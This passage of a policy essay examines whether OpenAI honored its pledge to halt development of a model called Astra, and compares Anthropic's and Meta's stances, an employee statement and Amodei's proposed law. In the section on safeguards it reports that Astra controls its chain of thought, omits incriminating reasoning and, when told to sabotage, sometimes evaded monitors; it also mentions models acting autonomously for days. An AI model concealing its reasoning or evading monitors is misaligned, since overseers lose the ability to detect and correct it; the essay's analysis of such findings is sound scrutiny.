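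This argument is weakest where it relies on OpenAI not having published its safeguards. The OpenAI framework requires the company to have "specified" its safeguards, not to publish them, so an internal document could have satisfied the halt rule. This is a serious flaw in the public promise OpenAI made in 2025, because outsiders cannot tell when the halt ends, but leaving the safeguards unpublished in 2026 did not breach that promise.

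The dates raise more doubt about whether OpenAI kept its pledge. Under its framework, staff choose a safeguard, decide how to measure whether it works, and set a level it must reach. The list that OpenAI published on August 7 contains no such levels. OpenAI may have had them internally, or it may have had only the list. On August 18 it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the weeks since the break-in, so it may have defined some of them after August 7. If it did, the halt rule required it to stop all work on Astra until it had finished defining them, but it paused only part of the work.

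OpenAI can reply that its framework was never meant to be all-or-nothing. Its separate rule on safeguards during development makes sense only if some development continues. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group must also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. But these passages apply once a standard exists, so they do not cancel the instruction to halt until then.

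Whether OpenAI kept the pledge also depends on when it took effect. If it took effect only with OpenAI's own rating on September 1, the August pauses were precautions it did not require. If it applied as soon as Astra had the capability, OpenAI trained the model for a while without any Critical standard, though the company could hardly have halted over a capability it had not yet found.

On balance, the evidence favors OpenAI. It acted before it was certain, stopped the work it considered inadequately protected, and accepted delays to its research. But if it broke the halt rule, it probably did so for days or weeks in August, by letting protected work continue while it finished writing the standard. Only the internal record could show whether that happened.

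### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI's pledge would mean little if the company could resume work with ineffective safeguards. On September 1 it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Its tests offer some support for that conclusion. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior.

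However, the system card also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on reading this reasoning. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI noted that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. Even so, the company released a model that is more dangerous than its predecessor and harder to monitor, and it is relying on better alignment to compensate.

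In late September OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters reported that the model fell short in alignment tests. The decision is further evidence that the company was willing to delay a product, but it does not bear on the promise to halt development because it concerned a release. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter.

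### Two other complaints against OpenAI

Johnston has also accused OpenAI of breaking rules unrelated to the Critical threshold. One accusation dates from February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the company's first model to reach High in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model widely inside the company. Critics said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

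The framework partly supports OpenAI here, since it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the danger these safeguards are meant to address, but it does not repeat the condition in the requirement itself. OpenAI's answer became much harder to use again after the Hugging Face break-in, because the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked in July. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. Whether those tests counted as wide internal use is debatable, but this is a stronger complaint about OpenAI's conduct before the letter than anything Sanders wrote.

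The other accusation concerns California's SB 53. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law at least three times that year, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In the document it wrote to comply with the law, OpenAI promised to place each new model in a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra do not include these tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks.

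If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI left out a required assessment of the danger that worried Sanders most. That would be a failure to report, but it would not show that the company should have stopped developing Astra.

### What Anthropic and Meta did

Anthropic took the opposite public position from OpenAI. On August 14, four days after the letter, it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that these safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might call for a pause. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

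The contrast is partly due to the companies' different rules, since Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold. But Anthropic's assurance was conditional, and the company gave it on the same day it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. An outsider could fairly ask why that did not justify at least a partial pause like OpenAI's.

Anthropic's rules did not require a pause. The company had not rated any of its models "highly capable" under its current policy, and it had withdrawn the 2023 pledge in February.

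Anthropic did support slowing down alongside others. Axios wrote that the company had called for a global pause in AI development in a June blog post. Nolan described Anthropic's June research more cautiously, as a warning that the world lacked the means to control the pace of AI that helps build its successors. Either way, the company's position fit the collective action argument it had given for dropping its pledge.

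Meta said less than the other two companies. It does not appear to have announced a pause or a Critical rating for any model after the letter, and there is no sign that it stopped developing new models. Nothing publicly known about Muse Spark required Meta to stop under its framework. But there is less evidence about Meta than about the other two companies, and it could have rated a model Critical without announcing it.

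### The employees' statement

Sanders cited *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, to show that the companies' own scientists agreed with him. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it within about a day. He was right about the seniority of the signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. He could also have mentioned that Dario Amodei, one of the three men he was writing to, had signed it.

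Sanders was less careful about what they had signed. According to Nolan, the statement says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down now. Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it when the time came.

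Sanders called this a "pause button", which is defensible, since people can want the ability to pause without wanting a pause yet. But he used the statement in a letter telling three companies to stop immediately and on their own authority. The signatories had asked for government help, which a senator is better placed to provide than the chief executive of Meta, so on this point the statement supported legislation more than it supported his letter.

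The usual explanation for the signatories' approach is that a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals. The Next Web thought this reasoning weakened Sanders's case. It does so only in part, because he asked three leading companies to stop at the same time, which would remove some of the pressure each puts on the others. But his letter did not go to Google DeepMind, whose employees had also signed the statement, or to any Chinese developer. Those rivals would have been free to continue, and none of the three companies could have verified that the other two had stopped. The signatories wanted tools meant to make that verification possible.

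OpenAI's experience in August suggests that companies can do more alone than this reasoning implies. It paused some of its most important work for weeks while its competitors carried on, and it still released Astra on September 3. One company can evidently sustain a short, partial pause, but this doesn't show that it could sustain an open-ended one. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned. The safety pledges were promises to stop alone if necessary, so a company that now says it can act only together with its rivals is admitting that it promised too much.

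### Amodei's proposals

In September Amodei called for slowing the pace of AI development, and Altman backed him. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that some lawmakers wanted more, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. On September 14 Altman called for federal regulation and government help negotiating an international slowdown treaty that would include China. OpenAI has since written that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress."

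Amodei became more specific in November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that mainly protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

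Amodei's plan resembles the old pledges in scope, because it would delay particular models and leave other development alone. It is closer to Sanders' proposal on who decides, since a government could stop a company that wanted to continue. Unlike both, it sets a fixed wait of 90 days. A company would know when it could resume, but 90 days might be far too short if its safeguards still did not work, so the power to block training would matter more than the delay.
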